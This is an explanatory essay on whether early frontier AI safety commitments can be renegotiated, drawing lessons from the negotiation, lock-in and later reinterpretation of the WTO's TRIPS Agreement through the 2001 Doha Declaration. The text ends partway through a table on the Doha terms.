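# Can early frontier AI safety commitments be renegotiated? Lessons from the TRIPS Agreement

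## The TRIPS Agreement, the AI commitments and the comparison between them

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) is a treaty that sets minimum rules on patents, copyright, trademarks and other intellectual property for members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Governments concluded it in 1994, and it took effect on 1 January 1995. Developing countries objected to parts of it, above all its effect on medicine prices, and won some changes over the next three decades.

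Frontier AI safety commitments are much younger than TRIPS, and most date from 2023 or later. They are promises or duties of the developers of the most capable AI models to assess and limit severe risks. Companies and governments wrote the early ones while the science was still unsettled, and legislators have since begun to build on them. This raises the question of whether those who must follow such rules can reopen them once they are in place. The same question arose with TRIPS, which has a long record, but TRIPS is a single case and binds states, whereas the AI commitments mostly bind companies.

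### Patents and compulsory licences

A patent gives its owner the legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. It does not give the owner permission to sell the invention, so a patented medicine still has to pass safety testing and win approval, as the WTO's *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006) explains. In exchange for the exclusive right, the inventor has to disclose how the invention works, and anyone may copy it when the patent expires. Defenders of patents usually argue that new drugs can cost a great deal to develop and that companies will bear the cost only if they expect to earn it back. Critics usually argue that a sole seller can charge more than poor patients or poor governments can pay.

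The main exception in the disputes over medicines is the compulsory licence, a government's permission to make or use a patented product without the owner's consent. If a health ministry wants a local firm to produce a patented HIV drug, Article 31 of TRIPS normally requires the firm to first seek a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms. If the firm fails to get one within a reasonable time, the government considers the request on its individual merits and limits any licence to a stated purpose. The licence cannot be exclusive, so the owner may keep selling the drug. The owner must receive "adequate remuneration" and can ask a court, or another independent authority, to review both the licence and the payment. In a national emergency, or for public non-commercial use, the ministry may skip the request to the owner, but the owner must still be paid.

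Another important condition was that production under a compulsory licence had to serve "predominantly" the domestic market. Countries with their own drug factories could work within that limit. Compulsory licences were least useful to the countries with the least industry, because they would have to buy from factories abroad, and the same limit restricted what those factories could export.

### The World Trade Organization

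The WTO writes and administers the rules of trade between its members and settles disputes about them. Its 166 members account for 98 per cent of international trade, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the World Trade Organization?*. It replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, a treaty without a strong organisation to enforce it.

Most new WTO rules need consensus, so a single member can hold up a change that nearly all the others want. When a government breaks the rules, the WTO can allow the injured country to retaliate with tariffs. The Council on Foreign Relations puts compliance with WTO rulings at nearly 90 per cent. Once intellectual property came under this system, a country that refused to grant a patent risked losing sales of its ordinary exports.

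The threat of WTO enforcement is weaker than it was. The United States has vetoed new appointments to the WTO's appeals body since 2017, and the body has had no members since 2020, so a government that loses a case can appeal to a body that cannot rule. TRIPS remains in force, and members have written its requirements into national law, which their courts apply regardless of what happens at the WTO.

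### What TRIPS required

TRIPS came out of the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, held from 1986 to 1994, and brought intellectual property into the multilateral trading system for the first time (WTO, *Intellectual property*). It covers seven kinds of intellectual property: copyright, trademarks, geographical indications (protected place names such as Champagne), industrial designs, patents, the layouts of integrated circuits, and trade secrets (USPTO, *Trade-related aspects of IP rights*).

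The patent rules caused most of the later trouble. The WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017) obliges members to make patents available for products and processes "in all fields of technology", provided that the invention is new, involves an inventive step and has an industrial use. Before TRIPS, many countries, including some rich ones, granted no patents on medicines. The agreement removed that option, though it still lets members exclude a few things from patenting, such as surgical methods and inventions whose sale a government must prevent to protect life or health. Members also cannot give a patent weaker protection because the owner imports the product instead of making it locally. Protection must last at least twenty years from the date of filing.

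Members also had to make these rights enforceable. Their courts had to be able to issue injunctions, award damages and order the disposal of infringing goods, and the remedies had to be strong enough to deter further infringement. Criminal penalties were required only for deliberate trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale. A poor country had to offer foreign owners a working remedy, but could do so without building a separate court system for intellectual property.

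These duties took hold at different times in different countries:

| Group of countries | Date by which the duties applied |
|---|---|
| Developed countries | 1 January 1996 |
| Developing countries, and some economies leaving central planning | 1 January 2000 |
| Developing countries, for product patents in fields they had not previously covered | 1 January 2005 |
| Least developed countries (the poorest states on a United Nations list) | 1 January 2006, later extended |

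The delays were less generous than the dates suggest. A developing country could not use its extra years to move its law further from TRIPS. If it did not yet patent medicines, it still had to accept patent applications for them from the first day, hold them, and examine them later by TRIPS standards. If it allowed such a medicine onto the market in the meantime, it generally had to give the applicant exclusive marketing rights for up to five years. Least developed countries had one advantage over other developing countries. Under the treaty, the council of members that oversees TRIPS "shall" extend their deadline if they make a properly reasoned request. On paper, they therefore had a right to more time and did not need to negotiate a new bargain for each extension.

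Article 1 of TRIPS lets members protect intellectual property more strictly than the treaty requires, but not less strictly. A country can lengthen its patents through domestic legislation alone, but to shorten them below the treaty's minimum, it needs an exception already in the text or the agreement of the other members.

### Three kinds of AI commitment

No treaty like the TRIPS Agreement governs frontier AI safety. The existing commitments take three forms, and who can change a commitment depends on its form.

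A company can bind itself by publishing a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company writes this policy and can revise it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, is an early example. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies and found a common structure. The developer names thresholds of dangerous capability and tests whether a model is approaching them. It commits to responding to more worrying capabilities by protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against more skilled thieves and adding safeguards against misuse. The policies also state conditions for halting development or deployment if those measures fall short.

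Companies can also make a promise together. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at the start. Nine have their headquarters in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's official page for the commitments (2024) also lists organisations that joined later, up to February 2025.

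AGORA, a public database of AI-governance documents, reproduces the short text of the commitments in full as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to explain how the company would keep its models below them. The firmest promise is not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risk under the threshold. Signatories also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to report publicly on it, though they may withhold sensitive commercial information and details that would increase risk if published.

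The pledge leaves each company to set its own thresholds. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", its home government, defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The sixteen first signatories had six home governments between them. Other states are covered only by a general clause under which a company will explain how, "if at all", outside governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its risks. A company could meet this commitment by explaining that it involves none of them.

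The pledge is voluntary by its own terms, and it contains no penalty, no body to hear complaints and no procedure for leaving. It allows signatories' approaches to change because the science is still developing. Approaches "may evolve", and a company that changes its approach will publish the change and its reasons. A signatory can therefore revise how it meets the commitments without asking the other fifteen.

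The third form is a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Only legislators can now release developers from the duty to have a framework, though developers still decide much of what goes into it.

The other two forms thus rely on the company's own framework. The Seoul pledge is largely a joint promise to write one, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that legislation now uses these documents as a source and point of reference. The paper also assesses twelve companies' frameworks against established practice in risk management. The median score is about 18 per cent, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 54 per cent. These scores depend on the criteria used, and low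 ones may partly reflect how young the field is. But if the frameworks are this thin, making today's commitments permanent would preserve a low standard along with the principle of having a standard.

### How TRIPS entered the discussion of AI

The comparison comes from a paper that predates the Seoul pledge, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* by Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023). They observed that most research on governing catastrophic AI risk dealt with the United States, China and Europe and treated other countries as marginal, and they set out to show that this was a mistake. Three of their four claims are technical. Countries such as India and Singapore might host the computers that train advanced models, supply the workers whose feedback shapes them, or have developers able to modify openly released ones. The fourth claim, which draws on TRIPS, is historical.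 They argued that states of the global south have repeatedly changed the design and use of international rules on trade, nuclear non-proliferation and climate.

According to the paper, the AIDS epidemic prompted developing countries, led by South Africa, to take the position that public health comes before patents. The African members of the WTO, joined by states such as Brazil and India, asked for a special meeting of the TRIPS council. In November 2001, WTO ministers meeting in Doha adopted a declaration that affirmed members' right to use compulsory licences. In August 2003, the members agreed to let countries without sufficient drug industries import medicines made under such licences.

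That is good evidence for what Abungu and colleagues wanted to establish, since countries with little part in the pharmaceutical industry did obtain changes to a rule that favoured it. It is weaker evidence that the rule was easy to correct, because a concession may go unused or a later agreement may take it back, and their account ends too early to show whether either happened. Their question was who has influence over international rules, so they did not examine whether AI commitments lock in. A rule is locked in when it persists because changing it takes a lot of money or effort, or because someone can veto the change, even if many of those bound by it would now choose another. Their analogy is also between one set of treaties and a possible future set, whereas today's AI commitments include company policies and state laws.

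### Changeable, by whom, and in which direction

Whether a rule can be renegotiated involves three separate questions. One is whether the rule can change at all. TRIPS can, since its members agreed on an amendment in 2005, which took effect in January 2017 after the required two thirds of them had accepted it. The Seoul pledge can also change, and its signatories expect it to.

Renegotiation here means a change agreed with the others bound by the rule. A TRIPS member that wants a lower minimum has to seek that agreement, whereas an AI company can revise its own framework without negotiating with anyone. Outsiders have no equivalent power. If Kenya's government decided that a widely used model needed a stricter safety threshold, it would have no say in the company's decisions, no standing under the Seoul pledge and no vote in California. It could pass its own law, but whether a developer complied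 or withdrew the product would depend on how much the Kenyan market was worth to it.

Developing countries mostly wanted fewer obligations under TRIPS, which was difficult because the treaty set minimum standards. Pressure to change the AI commitments could go either way. A developer in a close race may want weaker commitments, while a government that fears the technology may want stronger ones. Other governments may side with the developer, and Abungu and colleagues worried that countries hoping for rapid growth from AI would favour lighter rules. Under the Seoul clause on change, a developer can loosen or tighten its commitments and need only publish its reasons. It can therefore weaken them easily, but others may be unable to strengthen them.

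## What locks a rule in, and how TRIPS was locked in

TRIPS still requires members to grant twenty-year patents on medicines, as it did in 1995, although many member governments opposed the requirement from the start. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for why a rule can outlast its support. Which one applies matters because a rule that persists through habit and investment needs a different remedy from one that a single government can protect with a veto.

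### Path dependence

The idea of path dependence comes from economic history. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used it for a sequence of changes in which remote events, some of them accidental, strongly influence the final outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard. Around 1870 Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys by trial and error so that his machine's typebars would jam less often. Rival designs soon avoided the jamming, and by 1880 there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. But when touch typing arrived later in the 1880s, its inventors built the method around QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, which gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

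David attributed this result to three conditions. Typists' skills had to match their machines, the cost of using a keyboard fell as more people used it, and the investment in learning a layout was hard to reverse.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models the process in general terms. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, and chance events early on can lock an economy into one that is not the best available. For example, suppose that a standard is worth its own quality plus 0.1 for each other adopter. This rate comes from a table of Arthur's that Puffert, an economic historian, reproduces in a survey of the subject. An old standard has a quality of 10 and 20 adopters, and a new one has a quality of 11 and no adopters. A newcomer gets 10 + 2 = 12 from the old standard and 11 from the new one, and so chooses the old one.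 The next newcomer finds 21 adopters there and has even more reason to join them. The new standard can attract newcomers only while the old one's lead is below ten adopters, because ten adopters are worth one point of quality.

In the same example, the existing users also stay where they are. Each of the 20 has 19 fellow users and gets 11.9. Anyone who moved alone would get 11, so no one gains by going first. If all 20 moved together, each would get 12.9, a gain of one point. But if switching costs more than a point each, the group does better to keep the inferior standard.

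Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) brought the idea into political science and narrowed it. Pierson reserved the term "path dependence" for increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive than the alternatives. Many scholars had used it to mean only that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything. He illustrated the importance of timing with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw changes the share of one colour from a half to two thirds, whereas the thousandth changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can predict the final mix at the start, but after enough draws the proportions hardly change.

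Pierson argued that political institutions often meet the four conditions that Arthur said produce increasing returns. Institutions take a lot of resources to set up. People learn to work within them, gain from doing what others do, and try to back the arrangement they expect to win. Pierson added a source of increasing returns specific to politics, which is that a group with authority over the rules can change them in its own favour, so that a small advantage in power grows over time.

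### Vetoes, and rules that suit people

A rule can also persist because of legal entrenchment, meaning that the procedure for changing it gives someone a veto. Pierson's examples are the European Union's unanimity requirements and the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution. Legislators may create such barriers to stop rivals from undoing their work, or to make a promise credible by giving up the power to break it. Pierson treats these barriers as making an established path harder to leave. But a veto held by one beneficiary can keep a rule in place for decades, even if nobody has invested in it.

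Other rules last because most of the people under them are content. This is not lock-in, though it can look the same from outside because popular treaties also go unamended. One way to tell the cases apart is to consider what members would do if they could change the rule tomorrow by simple majority. They would keep a rule that suited them and repeal one that only a veto had protected. If increasing returns held the rule in place, they might keep it despite preferring another, because switching had become too difficult.

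### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

Some economists doubt that path dependence does much avoidable damage. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that early choices constrain later ones and asked what people could have known when they made them. Their example was the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Beta. If the formats were equally good and VHS won by luck, consumers lost nothing. If Beta later proved better in a way no one could have foreseen, consumers had reason for regret but had not chosen badly. The market failed only if people could have known that Beta was better and had a workable way to choose it or switch to it. They called this "third-degree" path dependence and thought it unlikely to last, because someone can usually profit by correcting a visible mistake. The owner of a better format, for instance, can sell it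 below cost at first and recover the money once it is widely used.

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the keyboard story. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that those experiments were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Puffert still defends the wider theory, arguing that people rarely know the future merits of a new technique, so a market can settle on one before anyone can correct the choice. Puffert adds that a contest over standards also decides who earns money from the winner, which a classification based on total efficiency leaves out.

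Pierson replies that politics lacks most of the mechanisms that correct mistakes in markets. A badly designed institution seldom faces a competitor ready to take its customers, and its performance is hard to measure. Politicians also have reason to neglect the distant future, because the difficulties of changing course come early and the benefits often go to a successor. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to use political capital on a pension shortfall that would be someone else's problem in 2010. Pierson acknowledges that governments, unlike markets, can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did in adopting metric measures, but he thinks they rarely manage this when switching is expensive.

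This reply makes harmful lock-in more plausible in politics but does not show how common it is. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their negative finding to private markets and said that less was known elsewhere. A treaty among governments is well outside private markets, where their objection is strongest.

### How governments negotiated TRIPS

When the Uruguay Round opened in 1986, the main international agreement on patents was the Paris Convention of 1883, which left members free to decide which kinds of invention could be patented. More than fifty countries granted no patents on medicines. Italy had introduced them only in 1978, and India protected only the processes for making drugs, not the drugs themselves, for at most seven years. In the early 1980s developing countries tried to loosen the convention further, so that governments could issue compulsory licences more easily, but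 rich countries blocked the revision.

American companies wanted to move in the opposite direction. Firms in pharmaceuticals, software, film and semiconductors, with Pfizer and IBM among the leaders, persuaded the US government that foreign copying was reducing the country's exports. They also wanted a forum other than the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers the Paris Convention, because WIPO had no means of punishing a breach. *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World* (Abbott, 2025) explains that WIPO's system relied on the International Court of Justice. The companies expected developing countries to honour patents more carefully under a trade agreement, because a breach might hurt those countries' farm and commodity exporters. Scholars call it forum shifting when one side takes a dispute over rules to another body where it expects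 a better result.

Ministers launched the round at Punta del Este, Uruguay, in September 1986 with an ambiguous mandate. It included new rules on intellectual property "as appropriate" and a framework on counterfeit goods. The United States, Europe and Japan read this as permission to write a complete agreement. Developing countries insisted for more than two years that they had agreed to discuss only counterfeits. They accounted for about 6 per cent of the world's research and development, so they could see that a wider agreement would mostly benefit others. Rubens Ricupero, then Brazil's ambassador, said its real purpose was to freeze the competitive advantages of the rich countries.

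Two kinds of pressure ended this resistance. The first came at the round's mid-term review, which began in Montreal in December 1988. Developed countries made clear that without a deal on intellectual property they would offer no concessions on agriculture and textiles, the sectors in which developing countries most wanted to export. By April 1989 the negotiators had agreed to discuss substantive standards for patents and other rights.

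The United States also acted outside the talks. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the government impose tariffs on a country whose practices it considers unfair. Brazil refused to grant patents on medicines or the processes for making them, and in October 1988 the United States put tariffs of 100 per cent on some Brazilian paper, drugs and electronics. That year Congress also created an annual review of other countries' intellectual property laws, known as Special 301. The United States named India as a priority target in 1991, and in 1992 withdrew duty-free treatment from about $60 million of Indian exports. The trade affected was small relative to either country's total, but the measures showed that refusing stronger patent protection might lead to trade penalties.

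Many governments hoped that a treaty with its own disputes procedure would end such penalties. The TRIPS preamble accordingly stresses settling disputes "through multilateral procedures". The hope was only partly fulfilled, because the United States still conducts its Special 301 reviews.

Developing countries did not present their own draft until May 1990, by which time the richer countries had been exchanging texts among themselves. The developing countries were also short of specialists, so a junior diplomat in Geneva might have to negotiate copyright with the director of the US Copyright Office. They still won some points, including language that partly survives in Articles 7 and 8. Together with New Zealand and others, they kept out a requirement to give drug companies exclusive rights over the test data they submit to regulators. They had much less influence over the enforcement rules.

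### A bargain made under pressure

The case for calling TRIPS a real bargain rests largely on what developing countries received in return. Rich countries promised to phase out their import quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years. They kept about half of that trade under quota until the final day, 1 January 2005, which was also the last deadline for developing countries to introduce product patents. Developing countries also gained better terms for farm exports and a tribunal where they could bring complaints against larger economies. Abbott describes TRIPS itself as a compromise between countries that demanded strong protection and countries that resisted paying more for technology, and he judges that it satisfies nobody but is tolerated by everyone. The richer side did not get everything it wanted and went on to seek stricter terms in other agreements.

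Critics describe the same events as coercion, and both descriptions can be accurate. A government that signs to keep its export markets and escape tariffs is better off than if it had refused, but it may not have wanted the patent rules and might not choose them today. Developing countries predicted the main cost of the rules and signed anyway, so the objection about imperfect foresight does not help explain why they accepted them.

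The bargain also affects Liebowitz and Margolis's test of whether a change would bring a net benefit. TRIPS moves income from the users of inventions to their owners, and people disagree about how much extra invention results. It could therefore be a poor deal for many members without being inefficient overall. Puffert's point about winners and losers fits this case better than a search for a mistake that everyone would gain by correcting. Those who gain from the patent rules have no reason to release the others without getting something in return, and developing countries had already used some of their strongest demands, on textiles and agriculture, in the original bargain.

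### The single undertaking

In the previous round of trade talks, which ended in 1979, governments wrote several separate codes that countries could join or ignore. In the Uruguay Round they negotiated a "single undertaking", which required members to accept almost the whole package. TRIPS therefore binds every WTO member, subject to its transition periods. The older trade agreement of 1947 lapsed at the end of 1995, so a country that refused the package over its patent rules would also have lost the market access that the older agreement guaranteed. A member can still leave the WTO on six months' notice, but it cannot withdraw from TRIPS and stay in the WTO.

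Increasing returns partly explain why TRIPS is hard to change, though they work differently here than with keyboards. A railway benefits directly when its neighbours use the same gauge, but a country does not clearly benefit in the same way when its neighbours lengthen their patents, and one that makes cheap copies may prefer to be the exception. Access to markets, however, becomes more valuable with each additional WTO member. If membership is worth 0.1 points for each other member, as in the earlier example, then it is worth 16.5 points to each of the WTO's 166 members, and a government would accept patent rules that left it 10 points worse off in order to stay in. These numbers are only illustrative, but negotiators could lock in an unpopular rule this way, by attaching it to something that members were unwilling to give up.

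Governments have also invested in TRIPS at home by passing laws, opening patent offices, and training examiners and judges. These investments are the set-up costs and learning effects in Pierson's account. Abbott calls national intellectual property laws "sticky" because revising them involves many interested parties and governments do not do so lightly. Members notified the WTO of 116 laws and regulations in 2024, and over the years these notifications have shifted from first-time laws towards revisions of existing ones. Later trade agreements, such as the one between Canada and the European Union, also incorporate TRIPS rules, so a country that wanted to abandon them might have to renegotiate several treaties as well as change its own laws.

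### Sanctions after a lost dispute

Under the trade system before 1995, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. Under the WTO, a panel hears the case, either side may appeal, and the final report stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The loser then gets a reasonable period to comply. If it does not, the winner may ask for permission to withdraw trade concessions of equal value. It should first look for concessions in the same field, but if that is impracticable or ineffective, it can choose another field, for example by raising tariffs on clothing in response to a breach of patent rules.

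India was the first developing country to lose a TRIPS case. TRIPS required it to accept and hold patent applications for medicines during the transition period. The government had told its patent office to do so but had not changed the law. The United States complained, and in December 1997 the WTO's appeals body ruled that an administrative instruction was not a secure enough basis for applicants' rights. India amended its patent law in 1999, years before its deadline for product patents.

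### The rules for changing TRIPS

The WTO's founding agreement gives authority over all its main treaties to the Ministerial Conference, a meeting of all members held at least every two years. Articles IX and X of that agreement provide three ways to change what a treaty such as TRIPS requires.

| Procedure | Effect | Formal threshold | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation (Article IX) | Settles what a provision means | Three quarters of all members | Members may not use it to undermine the rules on amendment |
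| Waiver (Article IX) | Suspends an obligation for a time | Three quarters of all members | It needs exceptional circumstances and an end date, and a yearly review if it lasts more than a year |
| Amendment (Article X) | Changes the text | Consensus, or failing that two thirds of members, to put it forward; then acceptance by two thirds | A change to rights and obligations normally binds only those that accept it |

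The figures overstate how easily a majority can act, because the veto that protects TRIPS rests as much on custom as on law. Article IX requires members to continue the earlier practice of deciding by consensus, which exists when no member present at the meeting formally objects. If consensus fails, the agreement allows a vote, and in principle 125 of the 166 members could grant a waiver over the objections of the rest. But members almost never vote, partly because each may want to block something later.

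Ratification, in which each member formally accepts a change at home, is a further obstacle to amendment. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) reports that the whole membership has never ratified any new agreement or amendment. As a result, two versions of TRIPS are in force at once, with the amended text applying to Côte d'Ivoire and the original to neighbouring Ghana. The WTO's collection of its founding texts up to September 2025 contains one amendment to TRIPS, the change on exports of medicines that took effect in 2017.

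The amendment procedure also makes it easier to raise protection than to lower it. Under Article 71, an amendment that only raises protection to a level all members have already accepted in another treaty needs no further ratification once they adopt it by consensus. There is no equivalent route for lowering protection. In practice, all members would rarely have accepted the stricter treaty, but the drafters evidently expected standards to rise.

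### The openings left in the text

The negotiators left some flexibilities, which let a state depart from the main rules under stated conditions. Two are general. Under Article 7, intellectual property should promote innovation and the spread of technology, to the mutual advantage of producers and users. Article 8 lets governments adopt measures to protect public health and nutrition, but only if they are consistent with the rest of TRIPS. Developed countries added this condition to a proposal from developing countries. It removes much of the article's force, because a health measure that breaks the patent rules cannot be justified under Article 8.

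The two articles can still guide how a tribunal reads the rest of the treaty. *The Objectives and Principles of the WTO TRIPS Agreement* finds that dispute rulings have rarely used them in their reasoning, despite their prominence in the text. Geiger and Desaunettes-Barbero note that commentators have often criticized the WTO's reluctance to apply them. A panel did give them some weight in 2018, when it upheld Australia's plain-packaging law for tobacco.

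Article 30 permits limited exceptions to a patent that do not unreasonably conflict with its normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests, taking account of the interests of others. A case against Canada in 2000 showed how much the interpretation of these words matters. Canadian law let generic drug makers use a patented medicine to prepare their applications for regulatory approval, and let them build up stocks during the last six months of the patent. The WTO panel accepted the use for regulatory approval but rejected the stockpiling, reasoning that an exception with no limit on quantity was not "limited".

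Article 31 does not restrict a government's reasons for granting a compulsory licence. Countries made more use of this freedom after 2001.

The remaining openings in TRIPS are the transition periods in Articles 65 and 66 and the reviews under Article 71. The delays for developing countries ended automatically, while least developed countries can still ask for more time. Article 71 requires the TRIPS Council to review how the treaty is working, first after 2000 and then every two years. The council may consider amendments in light of new developments, but it does not have to change anything. A government that wants relief can act alone under Articles 30 and 31 and risk a dispute, or pursue an amendment through Article 71, which means seeking consensus.

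### Change without a new text

Whether a rule has changed depends on more than its wording. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, object that research on institutions has concentrated on long stability and sudden collapse. They note that important strands of the work on path dependence find lock-in to be rare, and they describe four ways in which institutions change slowly:

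- Displacement removes old rules and puts new ones in their place.
- Layering adds new rules beside the old ones. A government may leave public schools alone, for instance, but introduce vouchers that gradually draw pupils and money away.
- Drift leaves the rules as they are while circumstances alter their effect. Japan's ruling party benefited from this when people moved to the cities and it neglected to redraw the electoral districts.
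- Conversion turns existing rules to a new purpose by interpreting or applying them differently. American officials and courts did this with a weak employment law of 1964, which became the basis of a strong system of affirmative action.

Mahoney and Thelen expect the type of change to depend on how strong the vetoes are and how much discretion people have in applying the rule. Weak vetoes allow displacement where discretion is low and conversion where it is high. Strong vetoes favour layering where discretion is low and drift where it is high. They consider conversion difficult under strong vetoes because opponents can often block new ways of applying the rule as well as changes to its text.

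WTO practice gives every member a strong veto, so displacement of TRIPS is unlikely. Layering is easier, because Article 1 allows stricter protection and two countries can agree on it without asking the rest. Members have no discretion over the twenty-year minimum patent term but a good deal over the grounds for a compulsory licence, and developing countries concentrated on those grounds when they sought a favourable reading of TRIPS at Doha in 2001. That attempt at conversion is harder to explain with the theory, because the countries that disliked the new reading could have vetoed it.

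The decline of dispute settlement is an example of drift. Members have not amended the enforcement rules, but the rules are weaker in practice now that a losing government can appeal to a body with no judges. Some members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators. Others have written trade agreements with much weaker procedures. The agreement that the United States and Malaysia concluded in October 2025 lets each side act under its own law if it thinks the other has broken the terms, and allows either to terminate it on 180 days' notice.

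Abbott expects the standards in TRIPS to survive even if the WTO does not, because national laws and other treaties now contain them and countries still want to protect their industries' investments. This forecast fits the distinction between a veto and accumulated investment. If the WTO's procedures collapsed, the veto over changes to TRIPS would disappear, but the national laws would remain. A country that weakened its patents could also still face tariffs, since the United States imposed them on Brazil in 1988 without needing a WTO ruling.

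## Changing a rule by interpreting it: the Doha Declaration

The countries bound by a treaty can agree on what its words permit without amending the text. Lawyers call such a joint agreement an authoritative interpretation, to distinguish it from one government's opinion of its own rights. Article IX of the WTO's founding agreement sets out a formal procedure for adopting one. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) offers a less formal route by requiring tribunals to take into account any later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning. Neither route requires members to ratify a new text, the step that delays WTO amendments.

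For example, TRIPS lets a government skip asking the patent owner for a licence in a "national emergency", but does not define the term. If all members agree that an AIDS epidemic can be one, the treaty's text stays the same, but a health minister who relies on the exception runs less risk of losing a dispute. The members have renegotiated the rule if some of them could have persuaded a tribunal that a long epidemic was not an emergency, because those governments have given up that argument. Otherwise, the members have only confirmed what the treaty already allowed.

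### The disputes with South Africa and Brazil

South Africa amended its medicines law in 1997 so that the health minister could allow imports of a patented drug from countries where the patent owner sold it more cheaply. About forty drug companies sued the government in 1998, and the law stayed out of use while the case was pending. Some foreign governments supported the companies. But in *Implications of the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, a study for the World Health Organization (WHO), Correa (2002) considered the South African measures compatible with TRIPS. The companies dropped the suit in April 2001 amid protests in South Africa and abroad, so no court decided whether the measures were compatible.

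The United States brought a WTO complaint against Brazil over a law that let the government license a patent if the owner did not make the product in Brazil. Its argument was reasonable, because TRIPS protects patents on imported products as fully as patents on locally made ones. But Brazil's government was paying for its citizens' HIV treatment and threatening to issue compulsory licences to lower the cost, and the complaint looked like an attack on that programme. The United States withdrew it in 2001 before a panel ruled.

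Both countries got cheaper drugs. *Trends in Compulsory Licensing of Pharmaceuticals Since the Doha Declaration* (Beall and Kuhn, 2012) records discounts for Brazil in 2001, and discounts and voluntary licences for South Africa between 2001 and 2003. But neither country had won a ruling that others could rely on, and the next government to try something similar could expect the same opposition.

### The negotiations of 2001

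In early 2001 the African members of the WTO asked the TRIPS Council to discuss medicines, and the council held a special session on the subject in June. According to a 2007 report on the WTO declaration by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), many members had at first doubted that the WTO was the right place for the discussion. Correa argues that developing countries asked for a declaration because officials who tried to use the flexibilities in TRIPS met resistance from companies and foreign governments, not because they found the agreement unclear. International organisations and scholars had already described those flexibilities at length.

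The African Group and other developing countries proposed a long text on compulsory licences, parallel imports, production for export and the test data that companies submit to regulators. They also asked for an evaluation of how TRIPS affected access to medicines. The United States, Japan, Switzerland, Australia and Canada circulated a rival draft that stressed the value of patents for research. European negotiators offered ideas on exports. The parties still disagreed widely when they left for Doha, and the WTO's draft declaration had two alternative titles, one about access to medicines and the other about public health.

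That autumn someone posted anthrax spores to offices in the United States. The government feared a shortage of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic patented by the German company Bayer. Beall and Kuhn describe how the US health department publicly reconsidered its policy on compulsory licences and then obtained a large discount. Canada also moved to override the patent so it could stockpile the drug. The United States now appeared to want for itself what it had opposed in Brazil. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), in *What the 2001 Doha Declaration Changed*, adds that the Bush administration wanted wider political support for its war in Afghanistan. Scholars disagree about how much either factor mattered compared with the developing countries' own organising and the campaigns that supported them.

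Ministers from 142 members reached agreement on 14 November 2001 after an all-night session. Lewis reported at the time that failure to agree on this text had threatened the whole conference, which was also meant to launch a new round of trade talks.

### What the ministers agreed

Paragraph 3 of the WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001) recognises both that intellectual property protection is important for developing new medicines and that there are concerns about its effect on prices. In paragraph 4, the ministers agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from taking measures to protect public health. Developing countries had wanted recognition that nothing in TRIPS could prevent such measures, which might have worked as a general exemption. The version they accepted also reaffirms members' commitment to TRIPS, so a government still has to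 base its measures on the treaty's own provisions.

The more specific points are in paragraphs 5 and 7.

| Subject | TRIPS before Doha | What the ministers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for compulsory licences | Conditions for a licence, but no list of permitted reasons | Each member is free to decide its reasons |
| National emergencies | A government may skip talks with the patent owner, but the treaty does not define an emergency | Each member decides what counts, and HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria and other epidemics can qualify |
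| Parallel imports | The treaty largely leaves the matter to national law | Each member sets its own rule "without challenge", if it does not discriminate between countries |
| Medicines in least developed countries | Patents and protection of test data due from 2006 | Neither due before 1 January 2016 |

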